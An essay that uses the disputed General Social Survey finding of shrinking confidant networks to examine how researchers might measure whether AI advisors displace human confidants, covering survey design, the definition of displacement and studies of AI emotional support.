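# Measuring whether AI advisors displace human confidants: lessons from the dispute over Americans' shrinking networks

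## The disputed finding that Americans lost their confidants

A confidant is someone with whom a person discusses matters that are important to them. Sociologists study confidants because these few people account for much of what a personal network does: they give advice, pass on information, shape opinions and are the most likely to help in a crisis. Researchers have long asked whether Americans have fewer confidants than they used to. They now also want to know whether using an AI advisor (any AI system consulted for personal advice or emotional support, from a general chatbot to a companion app) causes people to lose some of their human confidants.

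The nearest precedent is a dispute among sociologists that did not involve AI. In 2006, three sociologists reported that Americans had lost about a third of their confidants since 1985. For more than a decade afterwards, others argued that much or all of the reported loss was an artefact, meaning that it came from the way researchers collected the data and not from a change in how many confidants people had.

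### How a survey counts confidants

The disputed numbers come from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long face-to-face interview that the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) conducts with a random sample of American adults. In 1985 and 2004, interviewers told respondents to look back over the last six months and asked, "who are the people with whom you discussed matters important to you?" Respondents could give just first names or initials. If they named fewer than five people, the interviewer asked, "Anyone else?"

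Researchers call a question like this a name generator because it asks respondents to list the people with whom they have a given kind of tie. Asking for close friends, or for people who would lend money, would produce a different list. The GSS item is known as the important matters question, and a respondent's network size is the number of people they name in answer to it, usually two or three. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006), the paper that started the dispute, cites estimates of between 150 and more than a thousand for a person's weaker ties, which nobody expected the important matters question to capture.

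After recording the names, the GSS interviewer asked follow-up questions, which the literature calls name interpreters. These covered each confidant's sex, race, age and education, how long the respondent had known them, how often the two talked, and which of eleven kinds of connection (spouse, neighbour, co-worker and so on) applied. The interviewer also asked whether each pair of confidants were strangers or especially close, which meant asking about one pair for two names and ten pairs for five. Respondents who named nobody skipped all these questions.

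Much of the trouble comes from respondents who name nobody. Sociologists in this dispute call them "isolated". The term is too strong, because they may see plenty of friends and relatives without discussing important matters with them. Some of the zeros in the data are also wrong. A false zero is a respondent who has at least one confidant but is recorded as having none.

### What the 2006 paper reported

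McPherson and colleagues expected to find little change. Confidants are close, long-standing ties, and there was no obvious reason for them to vanish. What they found, comparing 1,531 respondents in 1985 with 1,467 in 2004, was a fall in mean network size from 2.94 to 2.08 and a rise in the share naming nobody from 10.0 to 24.6 percent. The most common answer went from three names to none. Their full distribution looks like this:

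| Confidants named | 1985 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 19.2% |
| 3 | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 18.2% | 6.5% |
| 6 or more | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Mean | 2.94 | 2.08 |

The table shows that more respondents named nobody in 2004 than in 1985, and that those who did name somebody gave shorter lists. Dividing each mean by the share of respondents who named anyone gives an average of about 3.3 names per list in 1985 and 2.8 in 2004. The extra zeros therefore account for roughly half of the drop in the mean and the shorter lists for the rest, so explaining away the zeros would still leave about half of the drop unexplained.

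The drop was steeper among confidants from outside the family. Between 1985 and 2004, the share of respondents who named at least one person unrelated to them fell from 80.1 to 57.2 percent, and the share who named a neighbour fell from 18.5 to 7.9 percent. The share who named a spouse rose from 30.2 to 38.1 percent. McPherson and colleagues could not explain the overall drop in confidants by changes in the population. Adjusting for age, education, marriage and race made it slightly larger, mainly because Americans had more schooling in 2004 and people with more schooling name more confidants.

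In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Social Isolation in America*, Healy (2006) called the paper important and its findings "striking". Smith-Lovin gave hundreds of interviews, as McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009) later recalled in *Models and Marginals*, and the press coverage focused on the raw averages and percentages.

The authors had described the finding more carefully than the coverage did. They warned in the abstract that the data "may overestimate the number of social isolates", and in the discussion called themselves "cautious (perhaps even skeptical)" about the size of the change. One worry was that the questions just before the name generator were about voluntary organisations in 2004 but about religion in 1985. They had told the GSS staff about an excess of zeros soon after the data came in, but the staff found no fault at the time. In 2009 they wrote that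 stressing the raw figures had not been "a good strategy".

### The correction and the quarrel that followed

In August 2008 the Berkeley sociologist Claude Fischer sent the authors and NORC a draft critique, which he published a year later. In September 2008 NORC announced that the 2004 data recorded 41 people as naming nobody when they had declined to answer and should have counted as missing. McPherson, Brashears and Smith-Lovin (2008) corrected the published results in *Erratum*. Fischer's *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* gives the corrected shares naming nobody, weighted to represent the adult population, as 8.1 percent in 1985 and 22.6 percent in 2004.

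The correction did very little to the finding. The gap between the two years went from 14.6 percentage points to 14.5, and because both figures dropped, the ratio between them went up, from about 2.5 to 2.8. (The 41 cases all belong to 2004, so the small change in the 1985 figure must have some other source. Fischer's account mentions only that the erratum weighted the data properly.)

Fischer thought the real problem was many times larger than 41 cases. The argument rested partly on oddities in the 2004 data, such as married, highly educated and cooperative respondents who named nobody, and partly on other surveys. In 2002 the GSS had asked people how many friends and relatives they kept in contact with, leaving out family at home and people at work, and then how many of these were close enough to discuss personal or important problems with. Only about 5 percent had no one. That is hard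 to reconcile with the 2004 result, in which more than 20 percent had no one even though spouses and colleagues counted. The 2002 question asked whom people felt close enough to talk to, while the 2004 question asked whom they had actually talked to in the past six months. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Fischer also had a result from McPherson, who in 2006 telephoned 839 of the 2004 respondents and asked them the important matters question again. Their answers looked more like those of the 1985 sample than like their own from 2004. McPherson offered several reasons why the second round might have produced more names, including the switch to the telephone, publicity about the study and the loss of respondents between rounds. Those are fair points, but a count that depends so much on the circumstances of the interview is a poor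 way to detect a twenty-year trend.

In their 2009 reply, McPherson and colleagues agreed that there were too many zeros in 2004, but they still found a change. The average number of names differed between the two years even when they threw out every zero in both. When they instead removed all the zeros that a statistical model marked as surplus, the share of isolated people still grew by roughly 70 percent, from about 6 to 10 percent of respondents. That is a substantial rise, though much smaller than the near-tripling that had made the news.

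Over the years researchers have offered five main explanations for the 2004 figures, and more than one of them can be true:

- The change was real, and longer working hours, longer commutes and new technology had left Americans with a smaller core of close ties and a wider spread of loose ones, as McPherson and colleagues suggested.
- A random technical fault, in the interviewing software, the interviewers' procedure or the coding, turned some 15 to 20 percent of respondents into false zeros, which was Fischer's leading suspicion.
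- The questions about organisations had tired respondents, or had taught them that each answer brings further questions, so that they kept their lists short.
- Some interviewers produced much smaller networks than others, a case that Paik and Sanchagrin made in an article whose abstract Lewis (2013) reprinted in *Buddy system*.
- The survey was in the field during a presidential election, when respondents may have taken "important matters" to mean politics, which people discuss with fewer others, as Lee and Bearman (2017), in *Important Matters in Political Context*, argued.

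Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation and New Technology* raises another possibility, which the 2006 paper had also mentioned. By 2004 people were having more of their conversations online or through other devices, and some respondents may not have counted these when asked whom they "discuss" things with. The same ambiguity could affect studies of AI advisors, because a person who types out a problem to a chatbot may or may not think of that as discussing it.

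### Where the evidence stands

Lee and Bearman rightly complain that participants in the debate often confused the share of people with no confidants with the average number of confidants. The distinction matters because later evidence bears quite differently on claims about each.

Later research has mostly not supported the claim that more Americans had become isolated. Brashears, the third author of the original paper, ran a new nationally representative experiment and found that networks were smaller than in 1985 but isolation had not become more common, according to Cornell University's press release *Americans' circle of confidantes has shrunk to two people*. Brashears added that measured isolation varies so much between surveys that nobody can yet say what its true level is. Pew Research Center similarly concluded from its 2008 survey that the number of truly isolated Americans was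 no higher, or only slightly higher, than a generation earlier. Fischer later reported in Boston Review that one of the original coauthors had admitted the finding was unreliable.

The claim about network size has held up better. Both Brashears and Pew found smaller networks than in 1985. Lee, Lee and Hartmann (2023), in *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America*, asked 41,033 Americans the important matters question between 2020 and 2022. The averages ranged from 1.62 to 1.68 names, and 13 to 16 percent of respondents named nobody. They note that no national survey since 1985 has found an average as high as that year's. Their figures are not quite comparable with the GSS, because they used volunteer online panels and counted no more than five names per person, while the GSS average allowed for more. Americans probably do name fewer people than they did in 1985, but it is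 still unclear how much of that decline is a decline in the number of people they confide in.

### Why the dispute matters for AI advisors

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of AI advisors name 2.4 confidants on average and everyone else names 2.85. Displacement could explain the gap, meaning that using AI advisors has caused a lasting fall in the number of people's human confidants or in the support they receive from them. The questionnaire could also produce this gap. A team studying AI will want to ask which systems people use, how often and for what. If those questions come first, heavy users will reach the name generator after a long run of follow-up questions that non-users skip, as members of organisations did in 2004. If people in both groups really have three confidants each, but the questionnaire leads 20 percent of heavy users and only 5 percent of the others to name none,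 the averages will be 2.4 and 2.85.

Errors can also hide a real effect. Suppose heavy users average 2.5 confidants and other people 3.0, and a fault of the kind Fischer suspected wrongly records one in five respondents in each group as having none. The measured averages would then be 2.0 and 2.4, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 0.5 to 0.4. In a small sample, that could be enough to make the team report no effect.

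## What it would mean for AI to displace a confidant

Even if a survey accurately showed that heavy users of AI advisors had, on average, half a confidant fewer than other people, AI might not have displaced anyone. People who are short of confidants have more reason to talk to a chatbot. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users, found that those with fewer close ties were more likely to treat the chatbot as a companion and also disclosed more to it. A gap between users and non-users therefore combines the effect of AI on people's networks with the effect of those networks on AI use. To separate the two, researchers first need to decide exactly what to estimate, before they write any survey questions.

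### Five quantities that get run together

Talk of AI "replacing" friends tends to draw on evidence about five different things:

- How many people consult AI advisors at all. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), for instance, reports that 20 percent of American adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, against 2 percent of those aged 65 and over.
- How often they do it. Someone who once asked about a row with a landlord and someone who confides every night both count as users.
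- Whether they turn to AI first. A person may go to a chatbot first and to a sister an hour later.
- Substitution, which concerns a single occasion: a person consults an AI advisor and would otherwise have consulted another person.
- Displacement, the lasting loss of human confidants or of their support that results from using AI advisors.

Everyone could use AI advisors daily, and ask them first, without displacing any confidants, if people would never have had those conversations with anybody else. Some conversations clearly are of this kind. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which shares its title with the 2025 study, 39 percent of Americans who use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes had told it things they would not tell other people. Frequent substitution need not lead to displacement either, since a man who takes half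 his work worries to a chatbot may still take the other half to his wife.

The 2025 study uses "substitute" in a different sense when it concludes that chatbots "do not effectively substitute" human networks. It means that chatbots do not give people what friends give them. Substitution as defined above depends only on what the person would otherwise have done, so a chatbot can take a friend's place in a conversation even if it is a poor replacement.

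Survey items on substitution can also be less informative than they sound. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Among those not in professional care, 81 percent agreed that AI "substitutes for some support I would otherwise seek" from another person or a professional, as did 56 percent of those in care. These percentages show how many people diverted some support to AI, not how much they diverted, and someone who had diverted one conversation in fifty could honestly agree. The item also groups friends with psychiatrists, although losing a friend is quite different from losing a psychiatrist.

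### Losing a conversation, a tie or some support

The important matters question covers six months. Someone who talks to a confidant every week has about 26 conversations with them in that time. If a chatbot replaced 25 of these, the person could still truthfully name the confidant. Network size is a blunt measure of displacement because, under the question's wording, a tie disappears only when there have been no such conversations for the full six months.

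A person can keep talking to someone but get less support from them. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 young American adults about coping with emotions. One had used a chatbot to research a medicine and later stopped taking it. Her doctor knew she planned to do some research but not how she had reached her decision, so the doctor had little chance to respond to her reasoning. A count of her confidants or appointments would show no change.

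A person may also stop confiding in someone who never helped much, and so lose a tie but very little support. A study needs to choose its outcome in advance, and ideally it would measure conversations, network size and support. Conversations over the past fortnight should change first, while network size can be compared with data going back to 1985.

### Displacement as a counterfactual

Take confidants as the outcome. For person *i*, let C<sub>i</sub>(0) be the number of human confidants they would have without AI advisors and C<sub>i</sub>(1) the number they have with them, both at the same date. The displacement for that person is

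C<sub>i</sub>(0) − C<sub>i</sub>(1)

and the average for a population of N people is

D = (1/N) × Σ [C<sub>i</sub>(0) − C<sub>i</sub>(1)].

Someone who would have had three confidants without AI and has two with it contributes 1 to the sum. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same person, and people asked about the difference can only guess. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), an interview study, 14 of 15 users of the companion app Replika named particular gaps in their human relationships that the app could fill, and users generally treated chatbots as supplements to people. They may well be right, but they can't observe how their relationships would have developed without the app.

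The definition of D has to specify the population. Suppose a tenth of adults use AI advisors, users lose an average of half a confidant, and non-users lose none. D is then 0.5 among users and 0.05 among all adults. Both values are correct, but they would give readers very different impressions. For comparison, the disputed fall in the General Social Survey between 1985 and 2004 was 0.86 confidants.

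"Without AI advisors" is also ambiguous. It could mean that one person stops using them while everyone else continues, or that nobody has them. The two differ because confiding takes two people. If a woman's closest friend starts confiding in a chatbot, the friend may call less often, and the woman may lose a confidant without ever having used AI herself. A comparison of users with non-users would miss this loss, or even make it look like a result of not using AI.

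D can be negative, which means people have more confidants with AI advisors than they would without them. The usual argument for a positive value is the social displacement hypothesis, which *Living with AI Companions* (2026) applies to chatbots. It holds that time and attention given to AI are no longer available for people. But AI can also make it easier to approach someone. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants told a chatbot how a certain person usually reacted to serious conversations, and used its answers to plan what to say and how to disengage. Another collected facts that helped her explain to her family what she was going through. A third accepted a chatbot's assessment that he had been in the wrong in an argument, and concluded that he had to apologise.

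For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental-health crisis. Afterwards, 18 percent talked to a peer and 20 percent sought professional care. Some would presumably have done so anyway, and the researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of a mental-health charity, where people inclined to seek help are easy to find, so these figures cannot establish the sign of D. One respondent used ChatGPT to write a message ending a friendship, so even help with a human relationship can leave someone with fewer confidants.

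Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose AI suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional or crisis support showed no such association. The first result may arise because people who have friends also mention them to the chatbot, which then suggests calling them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports early signs that AI companions both help human relationships and substitute for them, and calls rigorous study of substitution "urgently needed".

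### The diversion share

Substitution happens on a single occasion, so a study of many occasions needs to measure how often it happens. The diversion share is the share of AI consultations in which the user would have consulted another person if the AI had not been available.

The diversion share is nearly the same as the diversion ratio, which economists use to judge mergers. When a product's price rises, the diversion ratio to a rival product is the fraction of the lost sales that go to that rival. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* also describes an aggregate ratio, which counts sales diverted to a group of products. The diversion share is an aggregate ratio in which the AI advisor is the product a person leaves and all other people are the group of rivals.

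Britain's competition authority has difficulty finding enough shoppers who would switch because of a price rise, so it asks instead: "If this store were closed where would you shop?" The equivalent for AI would be to ask people what they would have done in a recent consultation if the AI had been down. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, a survey from September 2025, asked something close. When asked whether they would still have anyone with whom to discuss their mental health if they lost access to chatbots, 74 percent of respondents said yes and 17 percent said no. This shows whether people have an alternative, but not whether they would use it. Many of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants evidently had someone but did not confide in them, since 62 percent used AI partly because they did not want to burden or worry another person, while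 only 40 percent said they had no one they trusted to talk to.

*Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows that there is "no single measure of diversion", because the answer depends on what drives customers away. In one set of car data, the share of a model's lost customers who chose the "outside option" of buying none of the cars was about 30 percent lower when the model was taken off the market than when its price rose slightly. Something similar could hold for AI. A tighter limit on free messages would mainly put off people who hardly cared about the conversation, and they may be especially likely to tell nobody instead. Asking people what they would do if the AI were down would then overstate the share who would turn to a human confidant under a message limit.

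The following example is invented. Suppose researchers could establish what would have happened in place of each of 100 AI consultations:

| Without the AI, the person would have | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Talked to a friend or relative | 22 |
| Talked to a professional | 6 |
| Searched the web | 37 |
| Told nobody | 35 |

The diversion share is 28 percent. Suppose also that the 100 consultations prompted 12 conversations with other people that would not otherwise have happened, such as a call to a brother after rehearsing what to say. The net loss is 28 − 12 = 16 human conversations. If the consultations had prompted 30, the net gain would have been 2, and the diversion share would still have been 28 percent.

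The analogy with shopping weakens here because Conlon and Mortimer assume that each customer picks exactly one option, whereas a person can take the same problem to a chatbot on Monday and to a friend on Thursday. If five of the 28 did that, the AI only delayed their conversations, and the net loss falls from 16 to 11.

Even a correct net figure is weak evidence of whether people lost confidants. If 20 people made the 100 consultations in a month, a net loss of 16 conversations averages 0.8 per person, and perhaps none of them would lose a confidant, but if two people accounted for most of the loss, each might have lost one.

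### How ordinary tasks lead to confiding

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often consult an AI advisor without setting out to, which challenges the assumption so far that they know when they are doing it. Shi and colleagues argue that emotional support from general chatbots usually grows out of ordinary tasks, much as colleagues become friends by working together. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email and vents about the colleague it is going to. The reply is sympathetic, so the person says more, thinks better of AI as a listener, and is readier to bring it the next problem. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, because earlier choices make later ones more likely. They expect it to be stronger with AI than with a human confidant, since a chatbot is always available and never tired, and going back to people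 who are sometimes busy or distracted starts to feel harder.

This account makes two claims, and the evidence for the second is stronger. The first, that people begin confiding in AI without intending to, rests on an analysis of a Reddit community about AI companions, many of whose members had not been looking for a companion. Because these people ended up with one, the analysis cannot show how many others use a chatbot for email for years and never confide in it. The second claim, that the experience changes later choices, is supported by a 28-day trial in which people who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT became less inclined to prefer a human for personal issues. The trial measured stated preference, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, may not match behaviour. Preferences hardly changed among participants who had to keep to non-personal topics, but that restriction also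 kept them from drifting into personal ones.

If the account is even partly right, the diversion share is harder to interpret. Without the chatbot, the person with the tense email would have written it alone, so that consultation diverts nothing from other people. The diversion comes months later, when the same person has bad news and opens the chatbot before thinking of a friend. A low diversion share among new users is therefore compatible with later displacement, and researchers would have to measure the share repeatedly in the same people. People who drifted into confiding may also not describe themselves as using AI for emotional support, so a survey that screens on that phrase could count them as non-users.

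### Which ties could be affected

For someone with two confidants, one of them a spouse, no longer confiding in the spouse would be a severe loss. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, describes a woman who became less interested in talking to her boyfriend once she was talking to her AI companion. A respondent in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey valued being able to cry to AI "instead of bothering my husband". *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that married people viewed AI emotional support more favourably than others did. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents turned to AI because her trouble was with her boyfriend, who was her only support.

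Friends, by contrast, are vulnerable to displacement because people worry about wearing them out. Professionals are vulnerable partly because they are expensive and keep office hours. Among Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, 31 percent used AI because they could not afford professional support, and 29 percent because they could not get it soon enough. In many of those cases, there was no appointment for AI to displace. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) also found Reddit users who turned to chatbots alongside, and sometimes in place of, friends, therapists and religious communities.

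Acquaintances with expertise, such as a neighbour who is a nurse or a former colleague who understands contracts, may be the easiest to replace and the hardest to study. One person in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey called AI a great way to "tap expertise" on health issues and woodworking. Most such acquaintances would never appear in answers to the important matters question, so AI could take over much of their role without changing measured network size. Neighbours could also lose touch if asking for help now and then is what keeps them in contact.

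### Averages, and whether a loss is a harm

Suppose that among 1,000 users of AI advisors, 100 gain one confidant, 50 lose two and the other 850 are unaffected. The average displacement is zero, but if the 50 who lost confidants started with the two or three that Americans typically name, they now have one or none. A study that reported only the average would miss these losses, so the share of people with no confidants and results for groups chosen in advance are also worth reporting.

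The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests looking for displacement among people who have had suicidal thoughts. Participants who had had them in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as the rest, but more reliance on it and more harmful experiences. Some 16 percent of the sample, or about 33 people, agreed that AI was the only support they used for their mental health. Of these, 70 percent had had suicidal thoughts, compared with 48 percent of the others. One 21-year-old participant wrote of having pushed people away "with the excuse of not wanting to burden them". The researchers say they cannot tell whether AI displaced other support or was used where there was none.

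Not every lost conversation is a harm. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) describes a young adult who used to tell a friend about problems with a partner. After the friend went through a break-up and could not bear to hear about conflicts, the young adult turned to a chatbot instead, "out of respect". That counts as substitution, but it may have been kind to the friend. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was not out as LGBTQ+ and lived among people they described as homophobic and judgmental. Talking to those people might have done more harm than talking to no one.

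However, Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how much helping would inconvenience them. They caution that this may not hold in a mental-health crisis or an unsafe relationship. Where it holds, someone who always takes their troubles to a chatbot has fewer chances to find out that a friend would have been glad to listen. The friend may also lose something, since people often like being asked, and counting the user's confidants would not measure that loss.

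## What people name when asked with whom they discuss important matters

Counting names measures displacement only if respondents name their confidants, and the important matters question is hard to answer. While the interviewer waits, a respondent has to decide what "important" and "discuss" mean, remember whom they talked to over the past six months, choose whom to mention and decide when to stop.

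### What counts as important

Ronald Burt, the sociologist who proposed the question for the GSS, wanted it to ask about "important personal matters". The survey's board dropped "personal" after pretests, according to Marsden, Fekete and Baum (2019), in *Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research*. The broader wording covered more kinds of conversation and probably lengthened the lists. The final questionnaire also left out Burt's item on what respondents had discussed with each person, so the GSS has no data on the topics.

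In a 1999 study, Bailey and Marsden asked a convenience sample of 50 people to explain their thinking just after they had answered the question. *Weak ties and the core discussion network* (Small 2013) reports that 43 percent took the question literally, 28 percent thought it was about the people they talked to in general, 13 percent thought it was about people who were close or important to them, and the rest had other readings. This sample is too small and unrepresentative to show how common each reading is among Americans, but the same person could give quite different lists under each. For example, someone who often chats with a colleague wouldSname that colleague under the second reading but probably not under the third.

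The topics people discuss also vary. Bearman and Parigi (2004), in *Cloning Headless Frogs and Other Important Matters*, asked a representative sample of North Carolinians about their most recent important conversation. The most common subjects were money and houses (15.8 percent), life and health (12.4), ideology and religion (12.1), community issues (11.9) and politics (11.3). In Small's 2011 national survey, they were family (25 percent), work and education (16) and personal finances (12). The two studies categorized answers differently, and Small's respondents were living through the aftermath of a recession, so the gap is little evidence that North Carolinians are unusual. It does suggest that what people consider important depends on what is happening around them. Earlier survey questions and election campaigns can also affect it.

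A few of the topics people name sound absurd. Segelken (2014), in *Conversation subjects matter less than confidantes in social support study*, describes a national online survey in which one respondent was concerned that KFC was changing the colour of its chicken buckets and another had talked about brain cancer. Someone who names a trivial topic may still have a real confidant, since the respondent who discussed the buckets expected to be able to borrow money from the same discussion partner. Brashears (2014), who reports the survey in *'Trivial' Topics and Rich Ties*, found that the partner's role predicted whether support was available, but the topic did not. Brashears argued that some matters become important because they concern people who are important to us.

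The word "discuss" also makes answers harder to interpret. *Discussion Frequency of Issues Captured in Common Survey Questions* (Keskintürk, Kiley and Vaisey 2025) reports a survey of 2,117 American adults on how often they talked about the issues behind 88 standard GSS questions. Most people discussed most of the issues less than once or twice a year, and the most common answer was that they had not discussed an issue at all in the past year. Religious beliefs and general opinions of political leaders came up much more often. A respondent who takes "important matters" to mean national affairs may therefore have few conversations to report, even if they often confide in friends.

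### Remembering people or remembering conversations

Fewer than half of Bailey and Marsden's respondents recalled particular conversations when answering, although the question's wording invites people to do that and report who took part. Many named people right away with only a rough idea of "important matters" in mind, or listed the people they usually talk to.

In an experiment within a survey, Small recruited about 2,000 Americans from an online panel of volunteers and split them at random into two halves. One half answered the GSS question, and 17 percent of them named nobody. The other half had to recall the last time they had discussed something important, and 258 of them, about a quarter, said they had not done so in the past six months. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the second group was lonelier than the first. Some people evidently name discussion partners without having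 a particular discussion in mind, although some in the second group may have found it easier to report no conversation than to describe one.

A respondent who names people without recalling actual conversations may give a useful answer to a researcher who wants a list of close friends, but this is a problem for a study of AI advisors. Someone who took every worry to a chatbot for the past year might still name an old friend because that friend is the sort of person they talk to, so the loss of those conversations would show up in the survey late or not at all.

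Bearman and Parigi found that 20 percent of their sample could not point to any important conversation in the past six months. When interviewers followed up, half of these people said they had no one to talk to, and the other half said they had nothing to talk about. Both groups would probably name no one on the GSS, though only the first lacks people to talk to.

Respondents also forget a significant proportion even of their close contacts, according to Brewer's (2000) literature review, *Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks*. Brewer found no good way to predict who forgets the largest share, so researchers can't easily correct for the forgetting. Prompting for more names, repeating interviews and asking additional questions help slightly to moderately. In 1998 the GSS asked for the number of good friends people felt close to, and the median was 4. In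 2002 it asked separately about close friends at work, in the neighbourhood and elsewhere, and the answers added up to a median of 8. The two questions differ in wording as well as in year, but Marsden and colleagues think the separate settings probably reminded people of friends they would otherwise have missed.

### Whom respondents mention, and when they stop

People tend to name those closest to them first. Burt found that the first three people named were notably closer to the respondent than the fourth and fifth, and a 2004 study by Marin also found that people named earlier were closer. A respondent who stops early is therefore most likely to leave out more distant discussion partners.

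Interviewers have no natural point at which to stop asking for names. The GSS probes only once for more, and Marin showed that probing can lengthen lists appreciably. Marsden and colleagues warn that repeated probing may lead respondents to infer that the interviewer wants more names and to lower their standard of importance to supply them. On a web page, the number of empty boxes can similarly suggest how many names are wanted, so Small put one box on each screen.

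All this affects how many people respondents name. The GSS was also never in a good position to check whether they named the right people. In 1985 it asked respondents whether they felt equally close to everyone they had named and, if not, to whom they felt especially close, but it gave them no way to say that someone was not close at all. The GSS dropped the question in 2004.

### Discussion partners who are not close

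Small checked directly whether people's discussion partners are also the people important to them. After the GSS question, respondents listed up to five people outside their family whom they considered important to them, and then up to five relatives. They could repeat names they had already given. On average they named 1.69 discussion partners and 4.2 important people, and 45.3 percent of the discussion partners were not among the important people.

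The reverse gap is larger. Even if every discussion partner had been important, 1.69 out of 4.2 is only 40 percent, so at least 60 percent of the important people went unnamed as discussion partners. As only about half of the partners were important, the true figure is probably above three quarters. (Lee and Bearman describe Small as finding that almost half of the important people went unnamed, which is too low.)

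To find out why people confide in those who are not important to them, Small asked the other half of the sample why they had chosen the person they last talked to:

| Reason for choosing this person | Share of conversations | Partner not considered important |
|---|---|---|
| Good to talk to about any topic | 45% | 42% |
| Expert or insightful on the topic | 20% | 59% |
| Available when the need arose | 15% | 59% |
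| Another reason | 18% | 48% |
| Not sure | 3% | 79% |

Multiplying the columns shows that in about one in five of these conversations, the respondent chose someone unimportant to them because that person was knowledgeable or available. The choice of partner also fitted the topic to some extent. People discussing their careers were 85 percent more likely than usual to be talking to a co-worker, and people discussing health were 77 percent more likely to be talking to a health professional. But these increases start from low levels, since co-workers were the partners in only about 8 percent of all the conversations and health professionals in 3 percent.

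The 45 percent figure probably exaggerates how often people confide in acquaintances. Relatives were the partners in 64 percent of the last conversations, but people listed as important were the partners in only 50 percent, so at least 14 percent of the conversations were with relatives whom the respondent had not listed as important. Only about 18 respondents said they had talked to someone because of the family connection ("she is my wife", for instance), but by Small's measure about two thirds of those partners were unimportant. It seems more likely that some of these respondents left a wife or mother off the list than that they thought her unimportant. Typing the same name twice is tedious, and the instructions allowed repetition but did not require it.

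*The Avoidance of Strong Ties* (Small, Brant and Fekete, 2024) gives firmer evidence that people often fail to confide in those close to them. In a nationally representative survey from 2019, respondents named up to seven people they were close to, then reported whether they had talked to each one about particular recent difficulties or had avoided doing so. They were as likely to avoid a close friend or relative as to talk to them. Much of this avoidance was passive, meaning, according to a summary by The Society Pages, that the respondent never thought of that person as someone to talk to about the issue. Avoidance also depended on the combination of person and topic. Someone might tell their mother about trouble in a relationship but not about a career failure, and do the opposite with their best friend. This complicates the idea of a confidant as a fixed member of someone's network.

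### Similar lists can contain different people

Defenders of the important matters question point out that other name generators produce much the same kind of network. In an experiment published in 2000, Straits gave some students the GSS question and asked others for the people "especially significant in your life". There were a few differences in the composition of the networks and in the topics discussed, but none that mattered much. Klofstad, McClurg and Rolfe did something similar in an American metropolitan area in 2009, comparing "important matters" with "political matters". The lists were virtually the same length, and the political ones had somewhat fewer close friends and relatives and somewhat more co-workers. (The equal lengths are awkward for Lee and Bearman's election explanation, which requires people to discuss politics with fewer others.)

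Lee and Bearman reply that similar composition does not show that a question has captured the ties that matter to respondents. Suppose a woman names her husband, her sister and a friend from work in answer to one question, and her husband, her brother and a friend from church in answer to another. Both lists have two relatives and one friend, but only her husband is on both. Neither Straits nor Klofstad and colleagues could have detected this, because each respondent answered only one version.

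Researchers have to ask the same people both questions to see whether the names match. Perry and Pescosolido did this in 2010 with patients who had recently begun mental health treatment. The patients also discussed their health with about two thirds of the people they named for important matters. Despite this overlap, the health lists were much better than the important-matters lists at predicting how far patients trusted their doctors and how satisfied they were with treatment. A study of AI used for emotional support would probably do better to ask about emotional support than to rely on the GSS question.

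The defence is stronger for comparisons between groups at one time. If every group's lists mix close friends with colleagues who happen to be nearby in about the same proportions, the mixture need not distort the comparison much. But AI could change those proportions only among the people who use it, which could distort comparisons between users and non-users.

The names people give also change a good deal from one interview to the next. Marsden and colleagues describe a study in which Small, Pamphile and McMahan asked three cohorts of graduate students the important matters question three times during their first year. Well over half the names changed, though a few people appeared every time. New graduate students are an extreme case, since many have just moved and are meeting new people. Still, a researcher who follows AI users for a year and counts every name that disappears as a lost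 confidant will record many losses that have nothing to do with AI.

One remedy is to use several name generators. Jones and Fischer reported in 1978 that a single generator is prone to error and that a set is more reliable, and Brewer concluded that additional questions improve recall. In a small 1990 study, however, a single question about people in a given role, such as friends, produced more stable names over a month than a set of 20 questions about exchanges of help and company. A long set may recover more of a person's network each time without recovering the same part of it. It also takes more interview time, which is why the GSS settled for one generator.

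### What AI could do to the answers

Small's conclusions include an early version of the argument about AI. In the 1980s, someone with a health worry might have asked an acquaintance in the field or gone to a doctor, but by the 2000s they could look it up on WebMD. If enough people did this, the average American could lose one discussion partner and still have as many close ties. Small presented this as one possible reading of the GSS figures and had no data to test it.

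The argument is stronger for AI advisors, which can respond to the details of someone's situation at any hour. Small's results suggest that some people answering the important matters question name the knowledgeable acquaintances whom AI could most easily replace, as well as people who were simply available. The prediction that AI will replace these people first is an inference from how people chose whom to talk to before chatbots were common, and nobody knows whether they choose between a person and a machine in the same way.

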